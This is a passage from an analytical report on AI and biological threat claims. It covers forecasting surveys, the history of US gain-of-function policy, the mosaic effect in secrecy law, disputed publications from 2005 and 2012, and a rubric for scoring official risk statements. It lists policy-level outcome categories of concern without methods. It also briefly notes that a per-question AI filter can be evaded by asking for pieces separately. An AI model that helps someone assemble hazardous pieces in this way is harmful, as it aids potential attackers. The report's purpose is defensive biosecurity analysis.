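What happens in 2028 will not show which estimate is right either, because a year without a large human-caused epidemic is almost as likely at a risk of 1.5% as at 0.3%. Forecasters' accuracy on questions that can be settled sooner is also of limited help, since the 15 people who predicted the trial best had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%.

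Righetti replies that numbers show where people disagree. Two experts who both call the risk "serious" may have in mind probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred, and they would find this out only by writing them down. Splitting the estimate into factors also shows why they differ. The superforecasters who reviewed his model put the likelihood of science graduates attempting an attack at about three times his estimate. The experts were more doubtful than he was that people without a science degree would get past the practical obstacles. For some factors, two reviewers' ranges did not overlap. Data about criminal behaviour could help with the disagreement over how likely graduates are to attempt an attack, but another laboratory trial would not.

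Numbers can also expose contradictions within a group's own views that words like "low" or "worrying" would hide. Bridget Williams, writing with FRI about a forecasting tournament it held in 2022, reports that seven biorisk experts put the chance that pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100 at 1.01%, about 84 times the superforecasters' median of 0.012%. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about several ways a disaster could start, such as a laboratory accident or an attack by a state. Either some participants had not connected their overall estimate to its parts, or the experts were worried about something the questions did not cover.

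Forecasters in the tournament also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Some wanted to count only confirmed and successful uses of biological weapons, while others would have included attempts and suspected cases. Most chose the stricter rule, which gives a historical rate of zero for most of the attacks in the questions. The future risk could still be above zero, so the forecasters had to set their estimates above the historical rate by an amount they could not derive from the record.

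The reply works for estimates given with their factors and ranges, but not for a median quoted alone. "Experts put the risk at 0.3%" leaves out the 200-fold difference between the lower and upper quarters of the later survey, and the possibility that accidents account for part of the total.

FRI left its questions about catastrophic and extinction risks from pathogens out of the main tournament because written explanations and discussion might have produced hazardous information. It collected those probabilities in separate surveys that did not ask for reasons. FRI could then publish the numbers safely, but readers cannot see why a forecaster chose 1% instead of 0.01%.

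## Public lists of dangerous research

Like FRI, governments that oversee biological research have to avoid publishing hazardous details. But they also have to tell thousands of laboratories which experiments need special review, and anyone can read those documents, including someone looking for ideas for an attack. For more than twenty years, US policies have handled this by naming what an experiment might produce without explaining how to produce it. The policies are written for legitimate scientists, but people who warn about AI face a similar problem because they also have to name dangerous abilities in public.

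### From the Fink report to the 2025 order

In 2004 a committee of the National Academies' National Research Council, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, proposed that experts review seven classes of experiments before anyone carried them out or published them: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make an agent resistant to treatment, make it more harmful, make it spread more easily, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or enable its use as a weapon. The Fink report had no legal force, but it led the government to set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

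In March 2012 the government issued a policy on dual-use research of concern, which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered a project only if it used one of 15 listed agents and toxins, was likely to produce one of seven listed effects, and had results that someone could directly misapply. A 2014 policy gave universities their own review duties, and 2017 guidance dealt separately with potential pandemic pathogens.

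In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) combined this oversight in a policy with two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern, with a longer list of agents than before and nine outcomes. Category 2 covered work that could make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous to people, and it required a stricter federal review. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the range of agents and experiments that need review. The policy was still narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

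On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order is about "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that gain of function means any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and that such changes often happen in nature. The order's definition covers only research that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes.

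| Document | Agents | Outcomes | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | No fixed list | Seven | Recommended expert review |
| Policy of 2012 | 15 agents and toxins | Seven | Federal review and measures to reduce risk |
| Policy of 2024, Category 1 | A longer list | Nine | Review by the institution and the funding agency |
| Policy of 2024, Category 2 | Pathogens with pandemic potential | Four | Stricter federal review |
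| Order of 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven | Suspension of federally funded work |
| Policy of 2026 | Any biological agent | Seven | Ban on federal funding, with review of unclear cases |

All the binding rules in the table work mainly through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security. The Select Agent list is a partial exception because it also applies to privately funded laboratories.

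### The policy of July 2026

The order's deadline fell in early September 2025, and Reason (2025) reported that month that it had passed without a new policy. OSTP approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the government published it eight days later.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Its seven outcomes follow the 2025 order almost word for word:

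- enhancing an agent's harmful consequences;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making an agent resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- altering which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

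The small changes in wording all widen the definition. The order covered research that seeks or achieves an outcome, and the policy adds research with "a substantial risk" of achieving one. The order's entry on susceptibility mentioned only human populations, a limit the policy removes. The policy also defines a biological agent so broadly that a mould that spoils food would qualify.

The policy bans research with a listed outcome only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". Its examples of such consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, trade losses in an important farm commodity, and an information hazard. It sets no minimum number of deaths.

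A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes. The government may fund this work after an independent review body advises that it does not meet the definition of the banned kind. The lead scientist makes the first judgement and confirms it in writing. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution then weighs the risks and benefits, and the review body should answer within 90 days. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists have said their work is not covered. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

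The policy has replaced its predecessors, but the review system was still incomplete in late 2026. The 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until agencies issue guidance and set up the reviews. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue this guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, research that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already identified was still paused, pending NIH's own requirements.

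The policy still allows purely computational work, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent in a laboratory. OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. It starts to apply at the production stage of an attack and does not cover most of the planning stage. A threat claim about a design tool therefore cannot cite the policy as evidence that the government considers the tool's output too dangerous to create on a computer.

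### How a category can be public

Each of these policies names an outcome or group of agents and gives reviewers a test to apply, but omits the steps. For example, the outcome "altering which hosts an agent infects" shows that officials worry about agents crossing between species, which has been public knowledge since at least 2004. It does not identify a promising agent, the change it would need or a technique for making the change.

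Under the 2026 policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident, but a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Reviewers apply such tests to a specific proposal, which specifies the agent and methods and can be read in confidence. The public rule can stay general because the sensitive facts are in the proposal.

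As a result, outsiders cannot check how reviewers apply the rule. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of US policy in this area, gave the 2024 version an A minus and called it clearer and more specific than the old guidance. But he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky research, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times*. The 2026 review body must publish its recommendations every year, omitting anything that might compromise security or business secrets.

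Threat claims can use these categories. "AI could help a trained team make a known agent resistant to existing treatments" is more precise than "AI could help make an enhanced agent", and it gives a would-be attacker no more guidance than the published policies do, though it still needs to specify the number of deaths.

### Lists by agent and lists by outcome

The 2026 policy still has a list of seven outcomes, which closely resemble the seven effects of 2012, but it no longer requires that the agent also appear on a list. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026) traces most of the outcomes back to the Fink report. The government therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes the policy as a shift from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) does the same when it contrasts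 the earlier frameworks, built around a limited list of regulated pathogens, with a policy centred on the consequences of research.

Under that requirement, the 2012 policy did not cover coronavirus research, whatever the research might produce, because no coronaviruses were on its list. It would not have covered an entirely new agent either. The 2026 policy covers both, and a footnote includes mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

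Outcome lists therefore cover novel agents better, but they also cover more harmless work. Suppose that out of 1,000 projects, 100 use a listed agent, 60 could produce a listed outcome, and 12 do both. A rule that requires both sends 12 projects to reviewers, while a rule based on outcomes alone sends 60. The 48 extra projects may include the most dangerous one, on an agent that nobody had thought to list, but most of them could be routine. For example, scientists who want to test a vaccine in animals may need to alter which hosts the agent infects so that those animals can catch the disease.

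Companies that make DNA to order face the same change. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, writes that from 13 October 2026 a federal standard requires them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. The government had promised to issue guidance on how to do this before the deadline, but had not done so by 2 October. For companies that handle many orders, the practical approach is probably to use a list for quick decisions about known agents and judge the rest by function.

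### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* recounts that the announcement in 2011 started a long dispute and that researchers voluntarily halted such work until January 2013. The experiments were easy to classify because they clearly matched outcomes in the Fink report, but it was much harder to decide what the journals should print.

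In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the papers give their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. After the groups revised their manuscripts, the board voted in March 2012 to support publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that year.

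Opponents of publishing the methods thought that a skilled reader could use them to recreate the virus, and that most other readers needed only the conclusion. Supporters thought that the details could help scientists who monitor flu in birds recognise dangerous changes early, and would also help with vaccines and drugs. In its second decision, the board judged that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. Both sides agreed that the details were useful but disagreed about which readers could use them and how soon.

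Even a shortened paper would have revealed that such a virus was possible. Every other laboratory knew this once the groups had announced their results, and knowing it makes searching for such a virus more attractive. A policy category reveals less, because it does not show whether anyone has achieved the outcome or which agent they used.

The wider argument was about whether anyone should have done the experiments at all. Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, wrote in 2012 that scientists in the field might say, as he had, that the benefits outweighed the risks. On this view, a pandemic was more likely to start in nature, and the experiments would help the world stay ahead of one. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *The Fauci factor*, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the controversy began. He adds that the work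 could not predict the next pandemic, which came from a coronavirus.

His first objection is strong, since an analysis that starts after an experiment cannot inform the decision to do it. The second is weaker because H5N1 could still cause a later pandemic, even though the H5N1 work did not predict one from a different family of viruses.

The 2026 policy requires some decisions about publication at the start of a project. Before the review body sees a proposal, the scientist and the institution must write a plan for reducing the risks, which can include limiting what information is shared and warning journals before submission. This avoids a dispute over a finished manuscript, but nobody knows at the planning stage what the experiment will find.

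### Too broad or too vague?

Six of the 18 members who voted on Fouchier's paper opposed publication, although all of them could read the full text. When experts who have all the details disagree this much, general wording is unlikely to produce consistent decisions by itself.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) calls the 2026 policy's definitions broad, its penalties high and its line between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. It expects the policy to result in a ban on work that the country needs for future outbreaks. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, says in the same article that she thinks the policy was intended to "put a chill"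 on infectious disease research.

The policy's wording supports the complaint about ambiguity. Suppose experts think an experiment has a 15% chance of making an agent spread more easily, with serious consequences if it does. That is surely a "non-trivial likelihood", so the work is at least potentially dangerous. Reviewers could disagree about whether 15% is also "a substantial risk", which would rule out federal money altogether, because the policy doesn't define the phrase. One passage allows potentially dangerous research after review, but another describes a risk mitigation plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research. The policy also includes "epistemic" risks among those scientists should consider, without explaining what these are.

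Some of the complaints are older than this policy. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted that several experts had called the 2025 order's wording vague and overly broad. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports scientists' view that changing rules had delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses even before COVID-19. GAO (2026) observed in January that the vocabulary has kept changing too.

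The government replies that the old system was worse. ASPR's web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which shares the policy's title, says the new rules combine "multiple, complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". ASPR adds that the rules are not meant to impede basic or applied research and do not prohibit the development of essential medical products. The policy also tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medicines and vaccines. Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, defends leaving the grey areas to case-by-case review on the grounds that no set of lists can anticipate everything biology will produce.

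A single review body should decide more consistently than separate agencies would, at least for the proposals that reach it. But scientists first decide whether their own work might be covered. Someone who could lose five years of funding over a wrong answer may report harmless projects or drop them, while a more confident colleague reports nothing. Random audits will catch some work that should have been reported, but they will not restore harmless studies that scientists dropped before proposing them.

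The standard so far is therefore hard to call "clear". OSTP could come closer to the specific definitions Batalis called for, without describing any methods, by attaching a rough percentage to "substantial risk", for instance, or publishing invented cases with the correct classification. The review body's annual reports could also serve as precedents. A report could leave out the agent and the technique but include the outcome at issue, how likely the reviewers thought it was and what harm they expected, so that other scientists could recognise a similar case.

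## How separately harmless details can become hazardous together

Leaving the agent and the technique out of a public report gives little protection if readers can work them out from other documents. The mosaic effect is the name for this problem, in which harmless pieces of information become hazardous once someone combines them. US agencies cited it as a reason for secrecy decades before anyone applied it to AI.

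### A legal argument for secrecy

In *Halkin v. Helms* (D.C. Circuit, 1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over surveillance, and the government refused to say whether the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The court accepted the refusal, describing intelligence work as "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger operations. A seemingly trivial yes or no about one person could show that person's foreign contacts which lines the agency was monitoring, because the contacts know which lines they used.

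The U.S. Supreme Court's *CIA v. Sims* (1985) arose from a 1977 request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The request sought the names of the institutions and researchers involved in MKULTRA, a project in which the CIA paid universities and other institutions to study brainwashing and interrogation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Decides Sims* (1985) notes that the court ruled unanimously for the CIA. The court let the agency withhold the institutions' names as well as the researchers', because someone who knew the project well could often deduce from the institution who had done the work.

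The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) set the rules for classifying national security information. It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional "association or relationship" that meets the usual standards for classification and that the separate items do not reveal. The amount of information is not enough on its own. *§ 1203.302*, a NASA regulation, restates the rule.

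Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the effect uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but points out that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, also found the theory "essentially valid". But he wrote that agencies had asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and open to abuse. To prove that a record is harmless, a requester would have to know every other piece of information an adversary might hold, and the agency can always reply that some unseen piece would make the record harmful.

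Pozen wanted judges to examine agencies' mosaic arguments more closely. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court accepted the counterargument that a detail can look trivial to an outsider but important to an official with a broader view. That difference in knowledge is a good reason for the judge to ask the official for an explanation in private. An agency that makes a mosaic argument should be able to specify which other pieces matter, who could get hold of them and what they would reveal together.

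### How details combine

Suppose someone is looking for the one right option among 1,000, and three true details each rule some options out. The first keeps 20% of the options, the second 10% and the third 5%. By themselves they leave 200, 100 and 50 options. If the details are independent, meaning that each keeps the same share of whatever the others have left, the three together leave

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1

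The value of each detail to the searcher depends on what else is public. If the searcher can try only 10 options, the chance of finding the right one is 1% with no details. Publishing the second detail first raises the chance to 10%, a gain of 9 percentage points. But if the first detail is already public, publishing the second raises the chance from 5% to 50%, a gain of 45 points. The second detail multiplies the chance by ten in both cases, but the gain is five times as large when the first is already public. A publisher therefore can't judge how hazardous a detail is without knowing what others have published, and a detail that was harmless when it was published can become hazardous later.

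The details are often not independent. If all 50 options that fit the third detail also fit the other two, the three details together leave 50 options, the same number as the third alone. Official lists of agents overlap in this way, so someone who knows that an agent is in CDC's Category A learns almost nothing from hearing that it is also a Select Agent.

Details can also narrow the search more than the simple multiplication suggests. Two independent details that each keep half the options leave 250 of them. But if the two halves happen to share only one option, the details identify it exactly, even though each looks almost uninformative. The general formula is

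options left = N × k₁ × k₂ × k₃

where N is the number of options at the start, k₁ is the share that the first detail keeps, k₂ is the share of the remaining options that the second keeps, and k₃ is the share that the third keeps after both. A publisher who knows only how much each detail narrows the search by itself cannot calculate the result.

### Information hazards in biology

The mosaic effect is one way an information hazard can arise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk created by spreading true information that may cause harm itself or help someone to cause it. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues applied this definition to biology, where they argued that security rules still focused on materials.

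A "piece of the puzzle" is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be an experimental result, a broadly useful technique, or tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that scientists seldom write down. Information that can substitute for something else the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment, may be particularly dangerous.

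The hazard also depends on who is reading. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing facts that are easy to discover, because those groups probably know them already. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publicising even an easily discovered fact can be risky, since many of them would never have found it. Warnings about AI and novices concern the second situation, where experts already knowing a detail is a weak defence for publishing it.

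Secrecy can also make it harder to discover that a danger is smaller than it seems. In 2013 scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, and withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin worked against it. This limited the number of laboratories that could look for a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

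Lewis and colleagues say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Pozen's objection applies here, because a publisher who is always cautious when uncertain can withhold nearly anything. One compromise, suggested by the toxin case and supported by Lewis and colleagues, is to place a high value on information that would settle how large the hazard is. They would also weigh the worst case. For the toxin, they thought the worst case was a new terror weapon and not a global catastrophe, so the balance might favour at least limited disclosure. A result about a contagious virus would need a stronger case for disclosure.

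### The milk-supply paper of 2005

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University. The paper modelled a hypothetical botulinum toxin attack on the US milk supply and recommended defences.

PNAS and other journals had agreed on a policy for such papers two years earlier. Their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) accepted that some information was too risky to publish, "although we cannot now capture it with lists or definitions". In practice the policy had changed very little. Campbell's *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals* reports that PNAS had handled more than 100 papers involving Category A agents without rejecting, delaying or altering any on security grounds. The American Society for Microbiology had checked more than 500 manuscripts on select agents and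 withheld none. Perhaps none of these papers was dangerous, but editors who check one manuscript at a time would also struggle to notice a dangerous combination of papers.

Wein had briefed officials from the White House, DHS and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in the autumn of 2004. According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, he told reporters that an HHS official then asked for the paper, and that he took the subsequent silence to mean there was no problem. Shortly before publication, HHS asked the journal to withdraw the paper, which ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called "unprecedented". The journal took the paper off its schedule on 27 May, three days before it was due to appear.

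Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at HHS, called the paper "a road map for terrorists" in a letter to Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences. His two main complaints, quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, were that it gave very detailed information about weak points in the supply chain and very precise information about quantities. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* reported that HHS could only ask the academy not to publish the paper, because the government had not classified the data.

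Despite the delay, Wein described his scenario in *The New York Times* on 30 May, the day the paper had been due, and copies of the unpublished manuscript circulated widely. After meetings with officials, PNAS published the paper online on 28 June. Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, reported that the journal had made no substantive changes.

### Were the facts already public?

In *Modeling attacks on the food supply*, the editorial that accompanied the paper, Alberts (2005) defended the decision to publish it. He argued that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the article about quantities, and that anyone could immediately find online everything else in it that might matter to an attacker. He also thought publication would make the country safer. Many of the government's food protection guidelines were voluntary, so warning the public and the states could help get companies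 to follow them. Other scientists could also build on the analysis or correct it, which they could not do if only a small circle of officials had it.

HHS was not persuaded, and its spokesman Marc Wolfson objected to "this information being packaged the way it was", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report*. Showing that each fact is public does not answer this mosaic argument, because a model calculates a result from separate facts, and a search that finds every fact may still not find the result. Under the rule for compilations in Executive Order 13526, the question would have been whether the paper revealed a relationship that its sources did not, and Alberts answered that only for quantities.

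But HHS did not show publicly that the package would help anyone. Simonson at least identified the two kinds of detail that worried him. Wolfson mentioned only "a possibility" of consequences, a claim that no evidence could refute. Pozen criticised this kind of claim later that year.

Two critics of the paper, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, took a third view. They wanted scientists to rebut it rather than officials to censor it, the Federation of American Scientists' secrecy newsletter reported (FAS (2005)). They read an online manual that Wein had referred to and found that it covered an essential part of the work only in the most general terms. They concluded that Wein might have overstated the consequences by a factor of a billion. In a country of about 300 million people, a correction that large would reduce any death toll to less than one, so they were in effect saying that the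 attack would kill nobody.

Leitenberg and Smith's finding about the manual weakens both sides' arguments. A document can be public and still lack what an attacker needs, so "it is on the internet" is a weaker argument than Alberts and Wein assumed. For the same reason, a road map that relies on such a document may not work. The rebuttal also had a drawback, since it told readers what the manual lacked. Leitenberg and Smith wrote it from an unpublished copy of the paper, which shows that experts can criticise a paper without the journal printing every detail.

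Publishing the conclusions and recommended defences was easy to justify, because state officials and dairy companies were among those who could act on them. The precise details were harder to justify printing, and PNAS could have given them to officials and qualified reviewers instead, much as the government's biosecurity board later proposed for the H5N1 papers. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Nature News that the episode showed the 2003 statement was "not sufficient" and that journals needed real guidelines. Alberts suggested that the new biosecurity board, which first met two days after the paper appeared, should use it as a case study.

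### Combinations in a threat claim

The 1,000 options in the arithmetic can stand for an attacker's choices. Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are 20 possible agents, 10 obstacles that might stop the work, and 5 kinds of help an AI system might give, and that only one of the 1,000 combinations (20 × 10 × 5) leads to success. A warning that names the agent in that combination leaves 50 possibilities. Naming the obstacle as well leaves 5, and naming the kind of help that removes the obstacle leaves one.

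A date does not rule out any of these combinations. An actor tier does not either, since an attacker already knows how much training he has. A very high minimum number of deaths might rule out a few, because it suggests a contagious agent, but anyone planning an attack would already know that. A checker needs all three details to settle an event claim.

| What a claim states together | Value to a checker | Value to an attacker |
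|---|---|---|
| Actor tier, minimum deaths and date | High: they fix which event would count | Close to none |
| Actor tier, baseline and size of uplift | High: a trial can test them | Low: a rough idea of whether AI help is worth seeking |
| Broad agent class and attack stage | High: they show which evidence applies | Low, provided the class contains many agents |
| Named AI system and its uplift | High: evidence about one system may not apply to another | Some: it shows which system to try |
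| Specific agent, specific obstacle and the help that removes it | Moderate: specialists could repeat the test | High: it directs effort to one route |

The row on named AI systems is the most awkward because checkers need to know which model a developer tested, and companies have to report on their models by name, but an attacker could learn from those reports which chatbot gives the most help with biology. The attacker could also find this out by trying several. The danger grows if the same report describes a way around that model's safeguards, so the model's name and the method should not appear together.

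Leaving out one part of the most hazardous combination may not be enough, because the remaining details can reveal it. If only one of the 20 agents presents a certain obstacle, a report that describes the obstacle also identifies the agent. The CIA made the same argument in *Sims*, where it said that naming universities could identify their researchers. A company that wants to hide the agent must therefore also generalise any detail that would identify it, for example by calling the obstacle "a step in production".

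The details can also come from different publishers. One company might name the agent in its tests, a university might report where novices failed, and a third group might publish the questions that a model answered well. Each could have followed sensible rules, but nobody would have reviewed the three documents together.

A trustworthy warning also gives people reason to think a route is worth trying, an effect the arithmetic leaves out. Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. This is an argument against vivid public detail but also, uncomfortably, against warnings in general, including vague ones. A government that fully followed this argument could not tell hospitals what to prepare for.

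### How companies and laws handle redaction

AI companies publish much more about dangerous capabilities than intelligence agencies do, and they mostly decide for themselves what to remove. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the safety documents it must publish if this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

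These conditions address part of Pozen's complaint, because readers learn that something is missing and why, and investigators can examine the original if a dispute arises. But trade secrets and public safety are very different reasons to withhold a fact, and a company may be tempted to describe an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. An outsider who sees only "removed for public safety" is in the same position as someone whose records request was denied on mosaic grounds.

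Independent readers are a better safeguard because they can tell whether a redaction hides a hazard or a weak argument. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard gives this role to a body such as a government AI safety institute, and Anthropic's policy gives it to the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. A body that receives reports from several developers could also notice when details in their public versions become hazardous together, which no single company can do.

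Redaction works best when it is decided separately for each dimension. A developer could publish the actor tier, the baseline, the success rates with and without the model and the test date, then state that it has withheld the agent and the obstacle and that a named reviewer has seen both. Readers could then check everything else and would know which two entries they were taking on trust.

### When a chatbot assembles the pieces

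In 2005 an attacker who wanted to combine scattered facts had to find them, recognise which ones mattered and work out how they fitted together. A language model can do some of this on request. When Amodei warned in 2023 that he expected models to "fill in all the missing pieces", he meant partly this ability and partly knowledge that isn't in textbooks.

If a model can rebuild a compilation from public sources, withholding that compilation achieves less, which supports Alberts's position. But publishing each new piece also becomes riskier, because more readers will be able to connect it to the rest, which supports HHS's position. Which effect matters more depends partly on the models' safeguards. A filter that checks one question at a time has the same weakness as an editor who checks one manuscript at a time, since someone can ask for the pieces separately and combine the answers.

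Neither the computer-based study of novices nor the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much models help by combining scattered facts and how much by explaining single ones. An experiment could separate the two by giving all participants the same complete set of harmless documents and only half the participants a model. Both groups would already have the facts, so any advantage for the half with a model would have to come from selecting, connecting or explaining them.

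The American state laws on AI don't specify whether facts spread across a hundred papers count as "substantially similar" to a chatbot's summary of them. Legislators could borrow the test in the classification rule, which asks whether the summary reveals a relationship that the separate papers do not. They could adopt it without listing any agents or techniques.

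## Published statements compared on the same dimensions

Some official statements leave out even details that are safe to publish, such as an actor tier, a minimum number of deaths and a date. Scoring statements on the same eight dimensions shows where these gaps are. A statement gets 0 for a dimension it omits, 1 for a dimension it mentions but leaves open to several readings, and 2 for a dimension it specifies clearly enough that two readers would agree. The scores below are one reader's judgement, made for this report, and nobody has checked them independently.

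### The scoring rules

| Dimension | Scores 1 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A loose label, such as "malicious actors" | A level of skill or resources clear enough to sort real people by |
| AI system | "AI" or "advanced models" | A named model, a defined type of model, or a test that the model must pass |
| Agent class | One division, such as known or novel, or one kind of agent, such as viruses | A named agent, or a class that is both known or novel and contagious or not |
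| Attack stage | A vague activity, such as "weapons development" | Named stages, or a completed attack |
| Casualty scale | A word such as "catastrophic", or a comparison with a past event | A number |
| Baseline | An implied comparison, or a comparison with someone else | What the same actor has without the AI system |
| Probability | A word of degree, such as "substantial", or a ratio alone | A number or range |
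| Date | A vague date, a rate per year, or a date for only part of the claim | A year or period that a reader can check |

The word "could" scores 0 for probability. "Biological weapon" and "CBRN weapon" score 0 for agent class because they cover every agent. A document's publication date gets no points, because otherwise every statement would get one. Each score applies to a single claim and any definitions and explanations that the document attaches to it. If two scores seem defensible, the statement gets the lower one.

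### Five more official statements

Nine of the fourteen statements are cases already described. The other five are:

- In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). After naming biotechnology as a field of particular concern, they wrote: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising "from the most significant capabilities of these AI models".
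- President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a class of AI models partly by their dangers. One of these was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons. The order is no longer in force.
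- *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the Trump administration, warns that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens and other biomolecules".
- According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, several major developers released new systems in 2025 "with additional safeguards after they could not rule out the possibility" that those systems "could assist novices in weapons development".
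- The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that "frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology" and that chemistry is catching up fast.

### Two statements scored in full

Executive Order 14110 gets 2 for the AI system because it describes the models it covers as trained on broad data and having at least tens of billions of parameters. It includes models that have technical safeguards. The attack stage also gets 2, because the order lists everything from design to use and joins the list with "or", so help with any one of these is enough. The actor gets 1 because readers could disagree about whether "non-experts" includes a biologist with no weapons experience. The baseline gets 1 because "lowering the barrier" implies a comparison with an earlier barrier but doesn't specify which tools people had then.

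The other four dimensions (agent class, casualty scale, probability and date) get 0, for a total of 6 out of 16. A more generous reader could add a point because the definition also mentions a "serious risk" to security or public health. But "serious" could describe either the size of the harm or its likelihood, so the phrase adds no points here for casualty scale or probability.

The survey by the Forecasting Research Institute scores much higher. Its median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 1.5%, if AI matched a top team of virologists on a particular test. The death toll, probability and date each get 2. The AI system also gets 2, because the test determines which models count, and the attack stage gets 2 because the claim is about an epidemic actually occurring. The actor gets 1, because it is unclear whether "human-caused" includes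 laboratory accidents. The agent class also gets 1, because an epidemic implies an agent that spreads, but that agent could be known or novel.

The baseline is harder to score because the obvious comparison, the survey's starting estimate of 0.3%, was a forecast for 2028 as respondents expected it to be, so it may already include some help from AI. The baseline gets 1, which brings the total to 13.

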